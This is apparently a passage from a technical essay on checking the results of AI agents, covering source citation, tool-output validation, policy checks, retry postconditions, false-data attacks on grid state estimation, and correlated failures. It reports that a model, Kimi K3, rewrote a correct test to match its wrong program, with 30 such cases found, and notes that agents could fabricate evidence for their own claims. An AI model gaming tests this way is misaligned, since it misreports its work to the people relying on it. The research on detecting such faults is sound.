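The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, after a correction for how the researchers chose the sample. In a separate set of papers, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were also traceable. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check the number more closely, not evidence that it is false.

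A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the checker first, then the model to sort the remaining numbers for human review.

Checking an answer is easier when the agent has to name the source of each number. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) tested this with results from two simulated investment strategies. A search for the value alone accepted all eight numbers taken from the other strategy's run. A check restricted to the named run rejected all eight and still accepted the eight valid claims. It also excluded files that the model had written, since an agent could otherwise create the evidence for its own claims.

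An agent can take a number from the right source and still misstate what it means. In both option-pricing reports that Wu and colleagues examined, the agent copied a daily figure correctly but described it as annual.

### Requiring a source and a calculation

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, lets an agent finish only after it cites a successful tool call for every required claim. The call must cover the right entity and period, and software must get the same value when it repeats the stated calculation.

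In a test with 288 faulty cases, this method never let the agent finish with an unsupported answer, while an existing completion check did so in 252 cases. Without the recomputation step, all 36 altered values passed. Liu designed the faults to match the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the method handles unexpected errors. A later test with live agents included some new faults. In 66 unfinished tasks, the method again let through no unsupported answers, while the existing system let through 40. Both produced about the same number of supported answers.

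Strict matching also rejects many true answers. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the rule

for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ).

The rule requires every name, file path and number in the answer, ent(a), to appear in the set found in tool results, out(τ). A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to look up. When Qwen3.5-397B answered questions about software projects, 49.7% of its answers were correct, and all of those broke the rule. The model seems to have relied on its memory of the projects.

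The rule therefore tests whether tool results support an answer, not whether the answer is true. Rejecting an answer the agent gives from memory still makes sense for facts that may have changed, such as stock levels or whether a machine is running.

### A pipeline that requires sources

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, applies this kind of rule to a working research system. Its agents analyse data from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarization of X-rays. Most of the agents can finish a task only by submitting a report, and software accepts a number in the report only if at least one of these conditions holds:

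- it appears in a cited output of an approved analysis tool;
- it appears in the research request;
- the report gives its location in a cited paper.

Command-line output, failed calls, results from synthetic data, and files or web pages that an agent has read don't count. The software also checks that each cited output still matches its recorded hash. If a report fails, the software returns it to the agent with the reasons. The condition for papers is weaker than the others because the software doesn't check that the number is at the stated location. Zhou considers text extracted from PDFs too unreliable for this check.

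In one run, the agents had to reproduce 14 published measurements but had no approved tool for two of them. One agent calculated both values on the command line. The lead agent left them out because the calculation had not subtracted background radiation, though the rule would have blocked them anyway. The final report listed both as "not measured".

The rule is only as reliable as the approved tools. Agents can write new ones, which must pass automatic tests and a review by a model from a different company. When Zhou planted 65 defects, the tests stopped 18 and the reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, although many of its objections were to real weaknesses.

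Results can meet the rule and still be misleading. In the main reproduction, all 14 results were within three standard errors of the published values, but all 10 for polarization strength were too low. The pipeline reported this pattern but didn't find the cause. A related project traced it to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

The software also doesn't check that a number came from the right place in the cited output, or that the output used all the data. An approved tool written by a human had an indexing error that dropped the data from one of the satellite's three detectors. Its results would still have had a valid source, and a person had to report the error.

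## Testing results against independent constraints

An independent constraint can expose an incomplete result that would pass a check against the tool-call record. In Zhou's pipeline, for example, requiring data from all three detectors would probably have exposed the indexing error.

Constraints differ in how much they depend on the tool they test. The shop that sells desk lamps could use five kinds, starting with the most dependent:

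| Constraint | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | The tool's developer | Stock is a whole number |
| Range or age limit | The shop | Stock is between 0 and 500, and the figure is under an hour old |
| Outside total | Another system | The sites' figures add up to the total in the accounts |
| Law or identity | Physics, accounting or a written policy | Opening stock + deliveries − sales = closing stock |
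| Resulting state | The system that the action changes | After the order, the database holds one reservation for 40 lamps |

This order is approximate. An accounting rule owes nothing to the tool, but all the figures that go into it may come from there.

### Output formats

In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that provides tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. A server can publish an output schema, which lists the fields of a structured result and their types. The server must then return structured results that conform to the schema. The protocol recommends that clients check this but doesn't require it, so some may skip the check. It also recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model.

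The server's developer writes the schema, so validation shows only whether a result has the form the developer intended. The protocol's example weather tool must return a temperature, a humidity and a description of the conditions. Its schema specifies Celsius only in a text description, and validation checks only that the temperature is a number. A temperature of 72 in Fahrenheit would therefore pass, as would yesterday's weather or a humidity of 650%.

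Validation catches broken results. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a result that failed validation because it lacked required fields and contained a malformed date. It also describes a language-model service that returned null where later code expected content, which validation could not have caught because the schema allowed null. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), 7 of 18 reported problems with tool responses were mismatches of structure or format. That share probably overstates what validation can do, because developers are less likely to notice and report a wrong value that is well-formed.

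Most tools have no output schema to validate against. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 234 of 1,856 tools (12.6%) had one. Existing schemas seem to be well formed. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) examined 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers and found no serious schema errors, although more than half of the sampled servers could not be tested because they failed to start or needed credentials.

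A tool result can contain both a structured object and a text version, and *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't require applications to expose them in one common form. A client could therefore validate the object but give the model text that differs from it. Generating the text from the validated object avoids this.

A tool's behavior can also change while its schema stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared releases of several servers and found that the same call could have different effects even when the tool's description had not changed. Comparing schemas would not reveal such a change, which is another reason to record the tool's version.

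### Ranges and age limits

An operator can set limits that the schema leaves out. A humidity limit of 100% would catch the 650% reading, and a temperature limit of 45 °C for New York would catch the 72. But a limit catches a wrong unit only when the number exceeds it. If the server returned 40 in degrees Fahrenheit, the value would pass as Celsius, though the true temperature would be about 4 °C.

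An age limit should depend on how fast the value can change and how much margin the decision leaves. In the lamp record, the shop had 62 lamps at 09:00 and needed 40. If it never sells more than 8 an hour, the figure is safe to use for

(62 − 40) / 8 = 2.75 hours.

The figure was five hours old, so the agent needs a new one. An order for 10 lamps would have allowed 6.5 hours.

But the date usually comes from the tool, and many results have none. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol requires a freshness hint on lists of tools and certain other responses, but not on the results of tool calls. The hint also specifies how long a client can reuse a response, not how old the underlying data was. An old copy would pass any age limit if the server put the current time on it. The shop could test for this by looking up a sale it made a few minutes earlier.

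### Totals and counts held elsewhere

A total from an outside source can catch missing rows that recomputing from the recorded rows would not. In the revenue example, if the billing system separately shows six payments totaling $48,750, comparing either the count or the sum with the recorded rows reveals the fault.

It is best to compare both the row count and the sum of the amounts. The count catches missing or repeated rows but not altered amounts. The sum catches those unless two errors cancel, as when $500 is credited to the wrong customer. Neither would catch swapped store names, though separate totals for each store usually would.

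The total has to cover the same period and filters as the result. Many APIs return a total with each page of results, which can reveal that a page limit has cut off some rows, but it doesn't show whether the API has ignored a filter. For the people-search service that ignored a company-size range, fetching every record would only have confirmed the inflated total.

### An accounting identity

Suppose that an account opens the month at 100 and has three transactions:

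| Transaction | Amount | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | 115 |
| 2 | −3 | 112 |
| 3 | +8 | 120 |

The net of the transactions is 20, and the figures must satisfy

opening balance + net transactions = closing balance.

Here the closing balance should be 100 + 20 = 120. If a tool returns 130, the two figures differ by 10 and the check fails.

Now suppose the agent takes both the net and the closing balance from an export that stops after the second transaction. The net is 15 − 3 = 12, and the last balance in the export is 112. Since 100 + 12 = 112, the check passes, although both figures are wrong by 8.

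If the closing balance comes from the bank's own statement instead, the check compares 112 with 120 and fails. The difference of 8 is also a useful clue, because it equals the amount of the missing transaction. But the check would still pass if two transactions of +8 and −8 were missing, because they cancel out.

### The general case: false data in power grids

Engineers who run power grids have a general version of this problem. A control centre can't measure everything directly, so it estimates the state of the grid from meter readings and checks whether the readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how wrong readings can pass this check. They used a linear model of the grid:

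z = Hx + e

- z is the list of m meter readings.
- x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, such as voltage angles.
- H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, which gives the readings that each state should produce. It depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.
- e is the list of ordinary meter errors.

The control centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings:

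x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The control centre then calculates the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how far the actual readings are from those that x̂ would produce. If the residual exceeds a threshold τ, some readings are probably wrong. Engineers choose τ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Suppose that an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual is

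‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is unchanged even though the estimate is wrong by c. The false readings fit another possible state of the grid as well as the original readings fitted the true one.

The bank account is a small case of the same model. Let x contain the opening balance and the net, and let z contain the reported opening balance, net and closing balance. Then

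H =
| | Opening | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Reported opening | 1 | 0 |
| Reported net | 0 | 1 |
| Reported closing | 1 | 1 |

With c = (0, −8), Hc is (0, −8, −8). Adding this to the true figures of (100, 20, 120) gives (100, 12, 112), the figures from the truncated export, and the residual stays at zero. A closing balance of 130 instead of 120 gives a residual of about 5.8 if all three figures have equal weight. The best fit then changes each figure by about 3.3, so the residual shows that there is an error but not which figure is wrong.

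In the grid, an attacker needs to know H and alter the right meters. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 of them was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that such an attack would be difficult in practice because the grid's configuration changes often, many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd.

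They also prove that an attacker who can alter more than m − n meters can always create a hidden error. The account has three figures and two unknowns, so an attacker needs to control only two figures, and any two will do. The truncated export alters two without an attacker or any knowledge of H, because it calculates both the net and the closing balance from the same incomplete list.

### Why protected measurements help

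A protected measurement is one that the fault or attacker can't change. Sou (2018), in *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity*, gives a short explanation of why protection works. Let Hₚ be the rows of H for the protected measurements. A hidden error Hc must leave those measurements unchanged, so

Hₚc = 0.

If Hₚ has full column rank, the protected measurements alone determine the whole state, so the only solution is c = 0 and no hidden error is possible.

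In the account, protecting only the opening balance gives the condition c₁ = 0. The export's error, c = (0, −8), meets this condition, so a correct opening balance did not expose it. Protecting the closing balance as well adds the condition c₁ + c₂ = 0, so both parts of c must be zero. The shop could protect both balances by taking them from the bank's statements and using the export only for the transactions.

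More measurements don't help unless some of them are protected. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows that a grid with N buses (connection points) needs N − 1 protected measurements, however many meters it has. For the account, an agent could extract many more figures from the same truncated export, such as weekly totals, and they would all be consistent. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proposes protecting some measurements and also verifying some state variables directly.

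Even with protection, the test can't detect an error smaller than its tolerance. In their journal article, Liu and colleagues show that attackers can use this tolerance to do more damage.

The limit also applies to real power grids, which are not linear. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the residual as the distance between the readings and the set of readings the grid could physically produce. False readings pass if they stay close to that set. They trained a neural network on past readings from six simulated grids, with between 14 and 200 buses, and used it to generate false readings without knowing the properties of the grids' lines. The standard residual test accepted these at least as often as it should accept genuine readings, and a machine-learning detector accepted them even more often. Xiao and Weng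 conclude that grids need other defences besides consistency tests.

Some false readings may still be detectable. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that false data can pass the usual tests yet differ statistically from normal readings, and its title suggests that the data may contain too little noise. Similarly, if a shop's shelf counts normally differ from the database by a lamp or two, a month of perfect matches may mean that someone copied the database figures instead of counting.

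### Turning written policies into code checks

A policy can also serve as a constraint. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent receives a written policy, but its tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool correctly reports the cancellation, and nothing shows that the agent has broken a rule. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent wrong states, in which the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

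Some rules can go into a tool's input schema. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), a paper on rules for using datasets, generates both the schema and the enforced check from the same rule, so nobody has to copy limits by hand. But a schema can't contain the current state of the data. A schema that requires a booking number, for example, can't show whether the passenger has already flown.

Reddy and colleagues therefore wrote four checks that read the database before the agent changes anything:

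- A cancellation has to meet the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change has to follow the allowance for the cabin and membership level.
- The number of passengers can't change.
- The agent has to read a record before changing it.

Each check is ordinary code that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the database state, and either allows or rejects the call. If a check rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead. This prevents the crash from blocking a valid call, but the crashed check provides no protection.

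With these checks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs, with 15 attempts per task, gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five original attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers did not repeat the test. Newer models may break fewer rules and so gain less from the checks.

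The checks worked even in a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 for agents without them. The code uses the booking in the database rather than what the customer says, so it would give the wrong result if that entry were wrong.

The quality of the checks varied widely. The researchers compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task, including calls blocked by a fifth check on basic economy fares that they left out of the final set:

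| Check | Calls blocked | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all the improvement to the cancellation check. Of the five checks, it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, though only by 2 points, perhaps because other checks blocked some of the same calls. Removing any of the other four raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points. One of those four, the passenger check, was right every time, so a correct block doesn't always help the agent finish the task. In one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

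The checks didn't help in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce the main rules. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, mostly because a bug in a check blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. The evidence from the airline tasks is also limited, because the researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks and did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Some of the benefit may have come from the explanations that accompanied each rejection.

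### Checking whether an action took effect

After an action, an agent can compare the tool's report with the state of the system the action was supposed to change. This matters most when a request times out, because the action may have succeeded even though the reply never arrived. Resending a payment request, for example, could charge a customer twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks before retrying. It relies on a postcondition, which is a statement that should be true once the action has succeeded. The wrapper works as follows:

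1. It sends the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the tool clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper accepts the report.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it waits briefly and then reads the target system to test the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition is true, it reports success without retrying.
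5. If the postcondition is false, it sends the request again with the same key.
6. If the state is still unclear, it waits and checks again, up to a fixed limit.

The postcondition has to cover everything that matters about the action. For the lamp order, "a reservation exists" would hold even if the reservation were for 4 lamps instead of 40. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports that when a request to GitHub's server gave only a name for a new repository, version 1.3 made the repository public and version 1.4 made it private. To detect that difference, the postcondition would have to require that the repository is private as well as that it exists.

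Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an agent that retried without checking. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite with simulated tools, and each ran 25 times per task at each fault level. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone through, and other faults delayed updates or left them incomplete.

| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, check first | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, check first |
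|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking first reduced duplicate effects in every row, though the reductions for the customer task at low and medium fault levels fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Task success clearly improved only for the customer task at the high fault level. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the researchers told the other agent not to check and not to use idempotency keys.

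A separate test suggests that checking matters more than retrying. The success rate was about 58% for retrying without checking, 80% for checking without retrying, and 72% for checking and then retrying if necessary. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also introduce a new one.

The published procedure can miss silent errors because it tests the postcondition only when the outcome is unclear. A tool that reports success after completing half the work would pass at step 2. For important actions, it is safer to test the postcondition after a reported success too.

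The check itself can read old data. If the wrapper reads a copy of the database that hasn't received the update, it will treat the action as failed and send it again. The idempotency key then prevents a duplicate only if the service supports such keys. Tool descriptions often don't show whether a retry is safe. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had none of the optional annotations, which include a hint about whether repeating a call is harmless. The Model Context Protocol also requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The state can change again after the check, a problem that atomic guards address.

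### When the constraint is wrong

A constraint can reject a result that is unusual but true. In the airline test, 40 of the 42 baggage changes that the check blocked were part of the correct solution. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving tool calls, prompts a model to check whether arguments are reasonable, with example ranges of 0 to 1 for an interest rate and 0 to 12 for a clock hour. If applied to tool results, these ranges would reject 15:00 on a 24-hour clock and the negative interest rates that several central banks have set.

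Accounting identities can be wrong too, usually because they leave something out. Opening stock plus deliveries minus sales won't equal closing stock if the shop breaks three lamps or a customer returns one. It is better to add breakages and returns to the equation than to allow a difference of a few lamps, which would also hide small errors.

Idempotency keys can cause a similar problem. Mansoor and colleagues build the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time window. If a customer deliberately places two identical orders within the same window, both get the same key, and the service may discard the second as a repeat.

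Each added constraint can increase the number of correct results that are rejected. If each of 20 constraints independently rejects 1% of correct results, about 18% of correct results will fail at least one. Adding a constraint is therefore worthwhile only if it catches errors that the others miss.

Designers can reduce the problem by separating impossible results from unusual ones. A stock count of −5 is impossible, so software can reject it. A count of 600 in a shop that normally holds 500 could be an error or reflect a large delivery, so an agent should look for a delivery record before discarding the figure. Designers can test a new constraint on past results that staff have confirmed, including those from busy periods and rare events, to see how often it rejects correct ones. Once the constraint is in use, someone should review a sample of the results it blocks, as Reddy and colleagues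 did, because the success rate alone would not have exposed the faulty baggage check.

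## Why checks that agree can all be wrong

The earlier calculation for choosing K assumed that routes fail independently, in which case a few mediocre routes can give a very reliable answer. If the routes share a cause of failure, they lose most of this benefit, even though their results still agree.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose an agent checks a fact by two routes, each of which is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both routes are wrong

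0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose that a fifth of each route's errors come from one fault that affects both, such as a corrupt copy of a database that both routes read. That fault makes both routes wrong 1% of the time. Each route's other errors, which occur 4% of the time, are still independent. Both routes are then wrong

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 1.16% of the time,

which is more than four times as often. A third route that reads the same copy lowers the figure only to about 1.01%, and no number of further routes can bring it below 1%.

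Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If p is the error rate of one route, β is the share of its errors that come from the common cause and n is the number of routes, then

P(all wrong) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, the model gives these results:

| Share of errors from the common cause | Two routes wrong | Three routes wrong | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0% |
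| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% | 2.5% |

Two routes that share 5% of their errors are safer than any number of routes that share 20%. An agent that already has two routes therefore usually gains more from making them less alike than from adding a third of the same kind.

In the model, every route has the same error rate, the common cause affects all the routes whenever it occurs, and the remaining errors are independent. Real faults often don't fit these assumptions. If two of three tools read the same cache and the third reads the live database, a stale cache affects only those two, so the floor doesn't apply to all three.

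β is also hard to estimate. In the example, the routes disagree 9.5% of the time if their errors are independent and 7.7% of the time if their errors share a common cause. Someone who looked only at the rate of agreement would therefore prefer the pair with the common cause, which is more dangerous. Estimating β requires cases in which someone has established the right answer.

The earlier figures for K, which used an error rate of 10%, need the same correction. If a fifth of the errors have a common cause, the share of wrong conclusions rises from 1% to 2.6% with K = 2, and from 2.8% to 3.8% with K = 3. When the result is an exact count, independent errors rarely match, so almost every wrong agreement comes from a common cause.

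Checks that run one after another have a similar limit. Suppose that each of five checks catches 80% of wrong results. If the checks miss errors independently, only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of wrong results get past all five. But if 10% of wrong results contain a kind of error that none of the checks can detect, at least 10% will get through. The missing rows in the revenue example were an error of this kind.

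### The effective number of reports

The beta-factor model suits facts that a route gets either right or wrong. For estimates, such as a company's revenue, it is more useful to ask how many independent reports a set of related ones is worth. The usual formula is

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where n is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With ρ = 0.5, sixteen reports count as 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9. No number of reports can count as more than 1/ρ, which in this case is 2.

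The formula assumes that all the reports are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it for reports that descend from one source. Let Θ be the true value, E the value in the source and Rᵢ the value in report i:

E = Θ + ε,  Rᵢ = E + ηᵢ

Here ε is the source's own error, with variance σ², and ηᵢ is the error that an agent adds in reading the source, with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m reports has an error variance of

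σ² + ν²/m.

Averaging more reports from the same source reduces the error specific to each report but not the error they share. If σ² is the variance of the shared error and ν² is the variance of the error specific to each report, the correlation between two reports' errors is ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source.

For example, suppose a copy of the shop's stock database is typically off by 3 lamps, and each agent's reading adds its own typical error of 3 lamps. One report then has a typical error of 4.2 lamps. The average of sixteen reports from the same copy has a typical error of 3.1 lamps, compared with 1.1 for sixteen reports from independent sources. Bara's derivation assumes the errors follow a normal distribution, and the formula may be inaccurate for other patterns of error.

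### Why the reports don't reveal a shared source

An agent could discount related reports if it could tell which ones were related. Bara shows that the reports alone can't generally provide this information. Suppose that two reports each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that both reports say yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance that the answer is yes is still 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

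0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The reports are identical in the two cases, so any rule based only on the reports must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is 77.2%, which is wrong by about 7 points in each case.

Bara also gives a limit on what reports from fixed evidence can tell an agent. If Y is any set of reports produced only from the evidence E, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising, translating or debating a document therefore can't add information about the truth that the document lacks. A second reading can still be useful, because the first may have missed something. A model can also add knowledge from its training, but in that case it has not produced the report from E alone.

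Bara then tested how much this matters with a small language model. Each test used a memo about an invented company's quarterly revenue. The memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth since the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. Each memo's figures added up to a total that differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so the source itself had an error.

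Software combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue about 95% of the time. When the software treated the reports as independent, its intervals contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases with one report per company, but in only 26.3% with 32 reports from the same memo. The extra reports made the intervals much narrower but hardly improved the estimates.

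With sixteen reports from one memo, the intervals contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time. With sixteen reports from sixteen memos with independent errors, they contained it 92.7% of the time, the same as for a method that took the sources into account. The number of reports alone therefore did not cause the low coverage.

With a single memo, the method that allowed for the shared memo still produced intervals that were too narrow, with coverage as low as 85.0%. The model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo, and Bara estimated the correlation between its reading errors at 0.72. Combined with the memo's own error, this gives ρ of about 0.81, so 32 reports were worth only about 1.2 independent ones. If the reading errors had been independent, the 32 reports would have been worth about 2.9.

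When the correction also allowed for the repeated mistakes, coverage returned to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara chose to test this correction only after the simpler method had failed, but estimated the correlation from separate cases, which makes the result more convincing. The correlation of 0.72 describes one small model and one kind of invented memo, so applying it elsewhere would be unwise.

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. Bara tested software that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations, with four reports in each set. Rewriting the explanations in more varied language increased the average number of groups by 1.43, while increasing the number of source memos from one to four increased it by only 0.04. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, so the software may do better on ordinary reports. Still, this is a good reason to record where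 each result came from when the tool returns it instead of inferring it later.

Lineage records can show that two results are related, but the lack of a recorded shared source doesn't prove that they are independent. For instance, two datasets with different names and no recorded link may have sampled the same population.

### Programs written separately

Separately written code should at least protect against programming errors, and engineers once hoped that the errors in different versions would be independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a voter accepts the output that most versions produce. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed.

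Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers had revised the specification after problems in an earlier experiment. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

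The researchers then ran every program on one million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

The failures were far from independent, however:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 126 tests | 1,255 tests |
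| Three or more | Fewer than 1 test | 704 tests |

The expected numbers are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of the same tests. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed the same test.

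These programs had no code in common. Knight and Leveson suggest that they failed together because some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

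A shared misconception doesn't always produce failures on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. Differences in the surrounding code can therefore provide some protection even when programmers share a misconception.

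The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

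The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, its tendencies could be another cause of shared errors, one that was absent when Knight and Leveson's students wrote their versions.

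### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

An agent often writes both a program and the tests for it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this with 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures behave by dividing them into small pieces. Six models worked in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code before submitting. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) were wrong.

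In 71 of the 249 cases, the program and its tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one task, Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a material that hardens as it deforms. It misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected answers for its tests. The program passed all its tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

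Even a correct test doesn't help if the agent changes it. In a related task, Kimi K3 calculated the right stress for a test, but its program gave a different value. Kimi K3 then replaced the correct figure with a calculation that matched the program, and the test passed. Hamdi and colleagues found 30 cases in which the agent altered a test or reinterpreted its result instead of correcting the program.

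A more common weakness, found in 175 cases, was relying on general properties such as symmetry. A wrong program can have these properties too, just as false meter readings can satisfy the equations of a power grid. Language models assigned all these labels, and a case could have several. Three models made the initial judgments and agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases. A fourth model decided the rest, so the counts are approximate.

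The researchers then separated the two jobs. A coder agent wrote the program, and a tester agent wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but could not see its source code or the coder's conversation. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves, which made it harder to write code that passed the tests without doing the task. Only the tester could approve a submission.

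In one task, the coder's first version matched a known solution for a simple case, with a largest error of about 0.00000000001. But when the tester tried other loads and shapes, 7 of its 15 tests failed. The coder corrected one mistake, and further tests exposed a second. The third version passed all 27 of the tester's tests and the benchmark's own checks.

The tester approved 170 programs across all the tasks, and 16 of them (9%) were wrong. The rate was 27% for agents that tested their own work, but the comparison isn't fair because the new arrangement used two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, that were not among the six in the first test. Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing the new arrangement with single agents on the same computing budget.

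They don't explain why the tester missed the 16 errors. Both agents worked from the same task description, so they may have misread it in the same way, or the tests may have left something out. When the fault is in the data, a second model also adds less than a second source (see the next section).

### When two faulty sensors outvote a working one

Some of the clearest examples of a common cause come from aviation. The Airbus A320 and A321 each have three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight computers use the sensors to prevent this.

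In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the inquiry by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau where both worked. Three days before the flight, someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze while the aircraft was cruising. Both stuck at almost the same angle, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8.

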